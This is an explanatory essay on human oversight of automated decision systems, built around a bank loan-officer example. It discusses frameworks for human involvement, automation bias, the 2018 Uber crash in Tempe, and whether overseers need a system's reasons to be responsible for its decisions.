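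Whether the officer's answer affects the outcome depends on what happens after "stop". If the bank passes stopped files to a senior underwriter who decides them afresh, the upholsterer might still get her loan. The software is then one part of a larger process in which the officer's answer does affect the outcome. Anyone who applies the classification has to decide first where the process ends.

The second bank uses endpoint action, which has exactly one real query, at the end, and the human's answer is the output. The software puts the tax return, the bank statements and the score on one screen. The officer chooses the full loan, a smaller loan or a refusal, and the software sends the matching letter. If x is the application, the software turns it into a question t(x), and the decision is the officer's answer to that question:

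decision(x) = f(t(x))

Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction, because many different inputs can lead to the same question. Suppose the screen shows only the score, and the upholsterer has the same score as a man who really can't repay. The officer then faces the same question twice, and if she is consistent she will treat both applicants alike, however good her judgement is. If the screen showed the tax returns, she would face two different questions.

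The third bank uses involved interaction, in which the system and a human take turns over several real queries, with no number fixed in advance. The software finds four months without income and asks the officer for the reason. She can answer that the applicant has stopped trading, that a statement is missing, or that customers pay by the job. She chooses the last, so the software asks which document shows the total for the year. It then asks whether the applicant is likely to get her large spring contract again, and works out a loan with repayments due after each big job instead of every month. If the officer had said that a statement was missing, the software would have requested it and might never have asked about the contract. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) calls such queries adaptive because some of them depend on the answers to others. For credit scoring, Chiodo and colleagues suggest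 asking whether the applicant's postcode is relevant to the score and what information could replace a missing credit history.

This third design corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which a program may consult its oracle as often as it needs to and do further work on the answers. Every many-one reduction is also a Turing reduction, but the reverse is not true, so Chiodo and colleagues reserve "involved interaction" for processes that a many-one reduction could not carry out. A bank can therefore deal with a wider range of problems with the same officer if it lets the software go back to her. For example, nobody had listed the repayment plan as an option for her, and she might not have thought of it herself.

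Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction for this reason, and also because each exchange gives the human a chance to apply her own values or notice a mistake before the decision is final. They add that involved interaction makes the process more transparent but responsibility harder to attribute. An officer could miss out on all of the advantages by typing the first thing that comes to mind.

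On this definition, anyone who has asked a chatbot for a draft and then for a series of changes has already used involved interaction. It may be less common in systems that companies build for a fixed task. A 2024 catalogue by Andersen and Maalej contains three design patterns for involving a human while a system is in use. In one, a human makes the final decision based on the system's recommendation. In another, humans take over the cases that the system can't handle reliably. In the third, they accept or correct its output. Chiodo and colleagues classify all three as endpoint action or trivial monitoring.

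### Twenty questions or a million options

Suppose the software always asks the officer the same 20 yes-or-no questions, one after another, and then computes a result. Because the number of questions is fixed, a designer could replace them with a single choice at the end, even though the turn-taking makes the exchange look like involved interaction. The officer would pick from a list of all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible sets of answers, and the software would look up the matching result.

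In theory nothing has changed, because the officer gives the software the same information and it produces the same result. In practice, reading the list at one item per second would take her twelve days without sleep. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the long list is "completely unmanageable for a human". A person can answer 20 short questions because each one requires her to think about one thing.

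The trick also works when later questions depend on earlier answers, as long as the number of questions is limited, because the designer can then list every path through them. Without a limit, a complete list is impossible, which is why the definition of involved interaction includes the condition that nobody fixes the number of questions in advance.

Even the version with the long list is not quite endpoint action, because the software still has to look something up after the officer has answered. Such a small difference matters in a standard example from computability theory, the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish. Suppose an oracle reports whether a program will run forever. Querying it once and reversing the answer solves the halting problem. A many-one reduction can't do this, because it has to return the oracle's answer unchanged. Chiodo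 and colleagues leave open when this distinction matters for people. It seems unlikely to matter at a bank, because an officer who answers "yes" to a prompt about overturning a refusal has made the decision as much as one who presses "lend".

Chiodo and colleagues leave out the designs between endpoint action and involved interaction because they wanted to study the extremes first, though they say the intermediate designs may deserve the same analysis. These include processes with a limited number of real queries, such as the 20 questions, and what they call "one round of ping-pong", in which the software calculates, a human adds something, and the software finishes the calculation. The omission is unfortunate because much office software probably uses such designs. A loan officer who ticks a box marked "seasonal income" and waits for a new score is using one. She can turn a refusal into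 a loan, which the first bank's officer can't, but unlike the second bank's officer, she answers without knowing what the result will be.

It can also be difficult to find out which design a bank has. Anyone can see an officer at the desk, but showing that she has influence requires knowing the whole program well enough to establish that the software always sends her a real query. Real queries can also be pointless. If the software prompts her for the sum of 1 + 1 and uses her reply, the query counts as real, although the software could have done the sum itself.

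People can turn one design into another by the way they use it. If the officers at the second bank refuse everyone below a certain score and accept everyone else, the score alone determines their answers, and the process is a total function again. Chiodo and colleagues think this happened at the banks that relied on SCHUFA.

### Approval and veto

Kevin Baum, one of Kiener's co-authors on anticipatory oversight, and the legal scholar Johann Laux proposed a different classification in 2026, based on the human's causal role in the decision. The human's role is constitutive if no decision is made without her contribution. It is corrective if the system produces decisions by default and she can intervene from outside to prevent or change them. Baum and Laux define the older phrase "in the loop" as the constitutive role and "on the loop" as the corrective one.

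An approval and a veto differ in what happens when the human does nothing. Suppose one version of the loan system holds each refusal until the officer approves it, and another sends it at five o'clock unless she vetoes it. She could have the same file and the same power to stop the letter in both versions. But if she is ill on a day when the software produces forty refusals, all forty letters stay in a queue under the approval system, while under the veto system they go out to the applicants.

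This affects what people can ask her to answer for. Under the approval system, she contributed to every wrongful refusal by approving it, and the upholsterer can ask why she did. Under the veto system, she may only have failed to veto the refusal, possibly without ever opening the file. Whether that failure was her fault depends on how many files the bank expected her to watch, so a missed veto more quickly raises questions about the bank's conduct.

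One person can have both roles. Baum and Laux give the example of someone in a self-driving car. The car cannot choose a destination without her, so she is constitutive for that decision. It steers and brakes by itself while she watches, so she is corrective for the driving. It therefore makes little sense to classify a person, or a whole system, without specifying the decision. Baum and Laux also warn that the roles can conflict, because someone who helps run a process may find it hard to keep a critical distance from it.

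They divide the corrective role further by when the human acts. In the synchronous mode, she supervises the system while it runs and can step in immediately, as when an officer watches refusals come up and can stop any of them. In the asynchronous mode, she acts at another time, as when a team reviews last week's refusals and reopens the doubtful ones. In the anticipatory mode, she sets the limits within which the system acts and revises them after looking at the results. For example, a bank's credit committee might forbid the software to refuse a self-employed applicant unless it has a figure for the whole year, then check every three months whether the rule is working.

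The mode of involvement also depends on whose process is considered, because the provider and the deployer each have their own periods of design, use and inspection, one set nested inside the other. When the bank's credit committee meets to set the cut-off, the bank is still preparing its own system, but the provider's product is already in use.

Baum and Laux separate the human's thinking from her causal position. They compare a judge who weighs a risk score against her own view of the case with a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display. Both have a constitutive causal position, but the judge could have reached her judgement without the system, whereas the surgeon could not have reached the same judgement without the display. A loan officer who has the applicant's tax return is more like the judge. If she knows the applicant only through the software's summary,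 she is closer to the surgeon and may have nothing independent to check the software against.

### The compulsory sign-off

The two classifications differ on the first bank. Its officer has to press a button before any letter goes out, but she can only choose "proceed" or "stop". For Baum and Laux she is constitutive, because no refusal goes out without her. Chiodo and colleagues class this as trivial monitoring, because she cannot change the content of the decision. The table also shows the reverse disagreement.

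| The officer's part in the decision | Baum and Laux | Chiodo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Must press "proceed" or "stop" before a letter goes out | Constitutive | Trivial monitoring |
| Can stop a letter that otherwise goes out at five | Corrective | Trivial monitoring |
| Can replace a refusal with a loan before five | Corrective | One real query, so close to endpoint action |
| Must choose the outcome herself | Constitutive | Endpoint action |
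| Must answer questions until there is a result | Constitutive | Involved interaction |
| Helped to set the software's rules last month | Corrective, in the anticipatory mode | No human in the process |

The officer who can override a refusal does not have to act for a decision to be made, because the software's refusal stands if she does nothing. But she can change the result, so her involvement counts as a real query in which silence means "refuse". She has more influence over the upholsterer's loan than the officer who is required to sign.

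The classifications differ because they rest on different comparisons. Baum and Laux compare what happened with what would have happened if the human had done nothing, while Chiodo and colleagues compare it with what would have happened if the human had given another answer. A bank needs the first comparison to know what will happen when half its staff are ill. The upholsterer needs the second to know whether the officer could have lent her the money.

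The last row of the table shows a limitation of the oracle machine. A person who sets the rules changes the program T but is never the oracle that answers its queries. If she is the only human involved, Chiodo and colleagues would have to classify the system as running without a human, even though she may have influenced who gets a loan more than any officer did. Baum and Laux's classification includes her, but its main distinction puts a junior clerk who must press "proceed" in the same category as a manager who decides each case. They also accept that a person who approves everything without thinking is in the loop without providing any oversight.

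The word "trivial" can also mislead. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the power to stop a system may be crucial for safety. Whether it is depends on what happens if the system does nothing. The surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example needed only somebody who could stop the aircraft, but the upholsterer needs a loan, and stopping the refusal doesn't give her one. The first bank's officer therefore controlled whether the letter went out, but not whether the upholsterer got the money, unless "stop" sends the file to someone who can approve the loan.

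## Human overseers who are present but lack control

Suppose the bank replaces the officer's "stop" button with one that turns a refusal into a loan. She now has a real question to answer, and on the bank's flow chart she controls the result. But the upholsterer's chances have hardly improved. A manager must approve each override, and approves about one in fifty. The officer still has four minutes per file, and nobody has told her that the score is unreliable for people with irregular incomes.

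### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the assumption that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer can do this reliably only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does an override that the manager nearly always reverses.
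- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. This includes being able to pay attention, so a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander fails the condition.
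- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk. An officer who dislikes lending to the self-employed may have every other qualification and still be useless to the upholsterer.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. If they are right, a bank that takes away an officer's time or her override loses both a safeguard and a person who could fairly answer for the decision. An officer can be responsible for a wrong decision without being culpable, since even a careful one with a working override will misjudge some files.

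The bank controls most of what she needs. It can approve her overrides, tell her about the score's weaknesses and give her more time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the four conditions to job design, and recommends stimulating tasks, some autonomy and a role that the overseer finds meaningful. Designing the job this way may make good intentions more likely, but can't guarantee them.

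### Meaningful human control

The debate about autonomous weapons produced a similar idea, "meaningful human control." *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. The word "meaningful" matters because a person may supervise a system and still have no real influence on it if it acts much faster than she can follow.

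Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the phrase "meaningful human control" into a theory in 2018, adapting Fischer and Ravizza's account of control. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains the theory's two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a decision-making system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Under the tracing condition, at least one person must understand what the system can do and appreciate her own moral responsibility for its behaviour. The system includes the software and the people, rules and institutions around it.

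A score that gives too little weight to yearly income fails the tracking condition on its own, but the bank as a whole might still meet it if its officers reliably corrected the error. The bank can't meet the tracing condition just by writing "responsible for all refusals" into the officer's job description. Whoever is responsible needs suitable training and a practical way to act on that responsibility. That person could be the officer, a member of the credit committee or an employee of the provider. Unlike Sterz and colleagues' account, which concerns whether a particular overseer can do her job, this theory requires the whole arrangement to follow the right reasons and be traceable to someone.

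Kozlovski objects that the relevant reasons do not always favour one answer. Suppose a state loan scheme has money for one more loan. The upholsterer's business is small and safe, and a baker's is riskier but would create two jobs. If the reasons favour neither applicant, a system could choose either one and respond to the reasons equally well, so the tracking condition doesn't determine which it should choose. The objection applies less to the upholsterer's original refusal, because the bank's rules settled that case.

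### Where oversight breaks down

Chiodo and colleagues sort the ways in which human involvement fails into five categories. They began with observations from ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022, then compared these with the research literature. The list runs from purely technical failures to social ones:

1. The machine components fail, as when the model misreads seasonal income.
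2. The process fails, because the human has too little power, time or support, or hears about a problem too late.
3. The interface between human and machine fails. The output may be incomplete or hard to understand, or the human may lack training.
4. The human fails, through tiredness, distraction, bias or a lack of courage.
5. Outside circumstances cause the failure, such as unreasonable laws, public expectations or workplace rules.

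Chiodo and colleagues expect different designs to fail in different ways. If the officer can only stop a letter, she is passive and may become bored or afraid to object. If she makes one choice at the end, her decision depends heavily on what the screen shows her. A long exchange with the software may tire her, and being asked many questions can hide how little effect her answers have. These expectations are plausible, but they come from reasoning, not from measurements of how often each failure occurs.

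### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by the company's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat with instructions to watch the road and keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency, investigated the crash. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

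| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at roughly 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
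| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a bicycle fully in the car's path, can no longer steer around it, and begins a one-second delay in braking without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
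| 0.2 | Ends the delay, sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when she takes the wheel | Takes the wheel at 39 mph |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software had detected Herzberg early enough, but each time it reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane, when she was walking across the road. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

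Uber deliberately delayed emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the maximum braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the software slowed the car only gradually and did not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

Chiodo and colleagues write that the software predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and began evasive action. According to the NTSB, the software had only planned a path around the object at that point, and recognised an emergency 0.3 seconds later. They also say the operator had virtually no time to take control, because the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact. The alert was useless, but her job was to watch the road without waiting for one, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator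 would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

By the four conditions, the operator had causal power, since she could steer or brake at any time. Chiodo and colleagues classify the design as trivial monitoring, but someone who takes the wheel decides where the car goes, which is more than halting a computation. She also knew the system and the road, having completed three weeks of training and driven this route 73 times with the software in control. Chiodo and colleagues include fatigue among the causes, but the NTSB ruled it out.

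She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and her phone records show that it was streaming a television programme. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system poorly because it usually works. She put the phone there before she set off, so boredom during the drive can't fully explain what she did, although many people would struggle to watch an empty road for hours with nothing to do.

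Uber had made this job harder for any operator to do well and had made failure more dangerous. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, while General Motors' Cruise used two. Uber had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. Its fleet had travelled this route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

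Uber also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre repeated the scene with a motorised dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

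### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a system they had little control over does harm. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. Chiodo and colleagues add that a faulty system may then stay in use, because everyone thinks they have found the cause.

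The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors. The agency does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

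Chiodo and colleagues go too far when they write that the law failed to hold the company accountable "in any way or form". Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, and Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. A settlement is not a finding of liability, but it is a civil consequence for the company and is hard to reconcile with Chiodo and colleagues' statement that civil liability fell on the employee.

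Whether the operator was a moral crumple zone depends on which of her powers one considers. She could have watched the road, so she was not an innocent person blamed for a machine's failure, but she had no say in the braking delay, the missing second operator or the disabled Volvo system. Several parties were at fault, as in Kiener's account of abundant responsibility, but only the operator, who had no authority over how Uber ran its tests, was convicted. The NTSB nevertheless described the design in detail, and Uber afterwards restored the second operator, monitored operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's braking available while Uber's software was driving.

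### Following the recommendation

The Tempe operator had no recommendation to follow until a fraction of a second before the impact. A loan officer faces a different risk, because the software shows her a score before she makes up her mind. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other evidence should have led one to reject it. (Some researchers define it more widely and include failures to look for evidence at all.)

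*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses a 2023 experiment with 27 radiologists. They assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The study is too small to establish how often this happens in hospitals, but it suggests that expertise alone is not enough protection against wrong suggestions.

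Evidence from real workplaces is harder to interpret. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that classified suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation. The EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool and calls this a classic case of automation bias, but officers who agreed with a recommendation may have considered the case and found the recommendation correct. To demonstrate bias, a researcher needs cases where the tool was wrong and the person using it had evidence of this, as in the mammogram study.

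Some people follow a recommendation they don't believe. The EDPS notes that operators may be afraid to override a system in case it turns out to be right. The loan officer has good reason to worry, because if she approves a loan against the score and the borrower defaults, her name is on the override, whereas the bank will probably never find out about a wrongful refusal. She might therefore sign the refusal even though she has read the upholsterer's tax return and disagrees with the score. In that case, training her to notice errors would not help.

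The EDPS recommends that deployers presume decisions are automated when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and design the oversight accordingly. This seems sensible because a bank, for example, can find out how often its officers depart from the system's score, but an applicant can't.

### Feeling responsible for a drone

A bank could reduce errors by letting the software remove options that it classifies as unsafe. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the overseer's sense of responsibility. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the results of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera. A sound signalled the problem. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds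 to choose one or reject them all.

One of the four groups of participants could choose any of the six actions. For the other three, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one, depending on the group. The AI never removed the correct action, but in the tenth round every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one failure before they rated their own responsibility, and that of the AI and its developer, on a seven-point scale.

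People with one available action chose more accurately and more quickly than those in any other group. They also felt less responsible, thought they had contributed less to the crash and felt they knew less. Two options were enough to restore the feeling of responsibility. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt or in accuracy.

The gain in accuracy does not show that people oversee drones better when they have less choice. In the first nine rounds, the only available action was always the correct one, so a participant could get a perfect score in those rounds by clicking it without watching the video. The experiment shows that a perfect filter works if people accept its answer, but a real filter will sometimes remove the correct action.

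Participants with one option could only accept or reject the AI's choice, much like a loan officer who can only press "proceed" or "stop". Rejecting the choice could not save the drone. Participants rarely rejected it. The reported counts for the four groups add up to 50 rejections, although Faas and colleagues give the total as 44 elsewhere. Both totals are under 2% of decisions.

Faas and colleagues conclude that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. The tenth round casts some doubt on this, because none of the available actions could have prevented that crash. Even the people with six options had no meaningful choice, though they didn't know it. Their ratings may reflect the whole session. But the appearance of choice may have been enough to make them feel responsible, which would be useful to a company that wanted its operators to accept blame. Faas and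 colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices.

The study measured how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. An officer might feel responsible for a refusal she could not have changed, or feel no responsibility for one she could easily have reversed. The ratings also came from the overseers, and a victim or a court might divide the blame differently. Participants' ratings of the developer did not vary significantly with the number of options. The abstract reports the same for the AI, but the results show a significant difference in the AI's ratings between the groups with one and six options. Across the groups, participants held the AI and its developer equally responsible. This worries Faas and colleagues, because an overseer who treats the AI as a moral agent may assume that its recommendations already take moral considerations into account.

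### The case against oversight policies

The policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms and concluded in 2022 that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his warning that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency can justify adopting a bad system by saying that a human will check it, then blame the human when the system does harm. If Green is right, an ineffective overseer can be worse than none, because without one the agency might not have been allowed to use the system.

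Green wants agencies to produce evidence that people can oversee a particular system before relying on that oversight to justify its use. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, so a person wrongly refused would not have to prove that the overseeing official had been powerless. He does not conclude that agencies should simply remove the human.

Broader evidence partly supports him. Wilson and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of over a hundred studies, which found that humans and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did worse in decision tasks but better in tasks where people created something. When the AI was better than the human, adding the human made the result worse, but when the human was better, the combination outperformed both. An overseer who slightly lowers a system's average accuracy might still be worth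 having, though, if she prevents its most serious errors.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of the criticism, including that overseers miss errors, add their own biases and sometimes carry responsibility without any means of preventing harm, and that oversight may be humanly impossible in some settings. They argue that organisations should design oversight deliberately, appoint and train people for it, and judge it by whether harms become less likely and less severe. They distinguish three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than either human or system could alone. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues is mainly evidence against expecting the third.

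Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into several layers. An officer might check individual refusals as they come up, while an analyst looks for patterns over several months, such as too many refusals of self-employed people. A compliance officer would enforce legal and contractual duties. At Uber, someone assigned to review the recordings could have looked for distracted operators before anyone died.

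Their paper provides a framework and a template for documenting oversight, but does not test whether organisations that use them have fewer accidents. Some experimental evidence supports designing the human's role carefully. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the software proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has one member, the software decides. Otherwise, a human chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this made the joint decisions more accurate. However, the method requires a reliable estimate of the software's uncertainty, and a scoring model trained without data on seasonal income may assign high confidence to a wrong result for the upholsterer.

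Green's demand for evidence and the framework's evaluation requirement lead to similar practical advice. A bank could put files with known wrongful refusals among an officer's ordinary work and count how many she reverses. She should work under normal conditions, with four minutes per file and her usual manager. If she reverses very few, the bank could give her more time or show her the reasons behind the score, then repeat the test. If she identifies the errors but signs anyway, the bank should look at what happens to officers who override refusals.

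## Whether a human needs the system's reasons to be responsible

Suppose the bank improves the officer's job. Her override now works without a manager's approval, and she has half an hour per file, but the software still shows her nothing except a score. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that she often still can't be responsible for a wrongful refusal, because she doesn't know why the system recommended it. By responsibility they mean culpability. Their argument has five steps:

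1. When an AI-supported decision seriously wrongs someone, there should be a person who can deserve blame for it.
2. Often the only candidate is a person who makes the individual decision.
3. She deserves blame only if she was in a position to know what she was doing.
4. A recommendation without reasons often leaves her unable to know this.
5. A reason explanation, which gives the considerations for and against the recommendation, can put her in a position to know.

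They conclude that organisations should often keep a human decision-maker and give her the system's reasons. They say this is one good way to avoid a responsibility gap, and in some settings the best or only way. They allow exceptions where the stakes are very low or there is no time to read an explanation.

### Why blame the person who decides?

Step 2 needs the most defence, because the people who built or bought the system could instead be indirectly responsible, meaning that they are to blame for an earlier fault that led to the refusal. Baum and colleagues reply that there may be no such fault. Developers often can't test for bias against a group, because their data doesn't record who belongs to it, and overall figures can be good even when results for a few people are bad. Even the least biased system that anyone could build might be wrong in rare cases. In the Lamarr Institute's *That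 wasn't me!*, Eva Schmidt, one of Baum's co-authors, describes a recruitment system that a trusted organisation has certified as free of bias. The system discriminates only against people with a particular combination of race and gender, and nobody had noticed the discrimination.

These examples show that sometimes nobody is even indirectly to blame. But adding an officer only makes it possible for someone to be culpable. If she has the system's reasons, thinks carefully and still gets it wrong, nobody deserves blame, just as before. A bank that hired her mainly to have somebody to blame would be creating a moral crumple zone. The better reason to employ her is that she might prevent the wrongful refusal.

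### When the officer and the score disagree

A person can know what she is doing under one description but not under another. Baum and colleagues use the example of Herbert, a personnel manager who follows an accredited system's advice and rejects April, a Black applicant. The system is biased against Black women. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. Even if an explanation didn't mention race, but listed her college, hobbies and postcode as the main factors, he might recognise the college as historically Black and become suspicious.

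The problem is worse when the human and the system disagree. Suppose the officer reads the upholsterer's tax return before she looks at the score, and decides she would lend. Her reasons are good but not conclusive, since the income covers the repayments with little to spare. She then sees that the score is below the cut-off. The model may have handled the empty months wrongly, in which case the officer is right. Or its score may reflect something she missed, such as a high failure rate among businesses with one dominant customer.

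Her screen looks the same in both cases. If she signs, she may wrong the upholsterer, and if she overrides the score, she may leave the upholsterer with a debt too large to repay. Baum and colleagues conclude that either choice would be arbitrary. They add that even a manager who wanted to harm his company couldn't tell which choice would harm it.

Suppose the screen lists the four empty months as a strong reason against lending and the yearly income as a weak reason in favour. The officer knows that upholsterers' customers pay by the job, so she sees that the model has treated a normal feature of the trade as a warning, and she overrides it. If the screen had instead listed dependence on one customer, she could have phoned the upholsterer, learned that this customer had just closed its workshop, and signed the refusal. In both cases she would know what she was doing, and she would deserve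 blame if she ignored what she had found.

Baum and colleagues distinguish disagreements about facts from disagreements about how those facts bear on the decision. The officer's figure for the yearly income might differ from the model's, which she can settle by checking the return. Or both figures might include the same four empty months, but the officer and the model might differ on whether those months matter. Payment by the job is a disabler, their term for a fact that stops another fact from counting as a reason. Baum and colleagues want explanations to include disablers and to show how much weight each reason carried.

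This is more than the upholsterer needed to contest the refusal. She needed to know only that evenly spread income would have changed the result, but the officer can't tell from that whether the empty months counted against the loan directly or made the model give less weight to the yearly total.

The argument leaves out the third option of looking for more evidence. Even an unexplained low score could prompt the officer to read the file again or ask the upholsterer for her order book. If she found nothing wrong, overriding the score would no longer be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they say that a system without explanations is pointless if the human already agrees with it and undermines her responsibility if she doesn't. But searching without knowing what to look for is slow, so reasons are often the most practical way for the officer to meet the epistemic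 condition. The lack of reasons also doesn't excuse her if she never opened the file.

### Deferring to a good track record

The officer may not need reasons if she knows how often the score is right. If the bank had followed up 100 past cases in which its officers disagreed with the score, and the score was right in 80, it would be sensible for her to defer to it. Baum and colleagues concede this in a footnote, but they point out that the human and the system may have equally good records, and that for some tasks, such as finding the best job applicant, it is hard to tell who was right.

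The case for deference is strongest in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they are still not certain why lithium stabilises mood. Meanwhile, plausible explanations have led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Defenders of opaque medical systems conclude that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it may lead to deaths. They would restrict each system to the tasks on which it has passed tests. Critics reply that a diagnosis helps only if doctors interpret it properly and patients accept it, so a slightly less accurate system that people understand might do more good.

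This argument is harder to apply to lending. A drug trial compares patients who received the drug with similar patients who didn't. A bank learns whether its borrowers repaid, but rarely whether the applicants it refused would have. To find out, it would have to lend to a random sample of applicants below its cut-off, which few banks would want to do.

An average can also be misleading. Suppose 10 of the 100 disagreements involved people with seasonal incomes, and the score was right in only two of them. It was then right in 78 of the other 90, or about 87%. The officer should usually defer to the score for a salaried applicant, but not for the upholsterer. She can't see this difference in the overall figure of 80%, but reasons that mention empty months can help her decide which track record applies.

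The public may also see medicine as a special case. Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, cite British citizens' juries that put accuracy above explainability in healthcare but not in the non-medical cases they considered. In their own workshops, with 60 people in four countries, participants thought automated decisions reduced flexibility and compassion. Woodruff and colleagues use "negotiability" to mean the chance to go beyond a system's formal criteria. An applicant can hardly negotiate with a bank officer who knows only the score, though these preferences don't prove that the bank owes its officer reasons.

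Suppose, though, that the score's record is good and covers cases like the upholsterer's, and the officer defers to the score. She is answerable for this refusal, because she signed it and could have done otherwise. She can answer that the score has been right in four out of five such disagreements. That is a real reason, but it applies equally to every applicant in the same position and isn't based on the upholsterer's finances. The officer can therefore defend mostly the policy of deferring.

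Whether she is culpable for this refusal depends on whether anything marked the case as an exception. If the record covers only salaried people, she should have seen from the tax return that her ground for deferring did not apply, and she is to blame. If nothing marked the case as an exception, the error was a risk accepted in adopting the policy. She knew that she was taking roughly a one-in-five chance of refusing someone who qualified, and she can be responsible for taking it. But the credit committee is more likely to have adopted the policy, in which case it has to explain why the risk was acceptable. A track record can therefore justify deference without providing what Baum and colleagues wanted, a person who understands the individual case, but it doesn't follow that nobody is responsible.

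### Actual reasons and plausible ones

A system's explanation could mislead the officer if it sounds right but has little to do with the score. Baum and colleagues therefore require a reason explanation to give information that contributed to the output. They distinguish normative reasons, facts that favour an action, from motivating reasons, the considerations someone acts on, whether or not they are true. A person who eats spinach because she wrongly believes it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason that isn't a fact. The officer needs something like the system's motivating reasons, because she is looking for its mistakes. Baum and colleagues use "motivating reasons" loosely for software, to mean information that plays a certain role in determining the output, without assuming that the software is aware of anything.

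Such reasons can be difficult to extract. A neural network may contain nothing that corresponds to weighing one consideration against another. If it does, the process may be spread over many artificial neurons or too complicated for a person to follow. Baum and colleagues answer that explanations of human actions also simplify complicated processes and are still useful.

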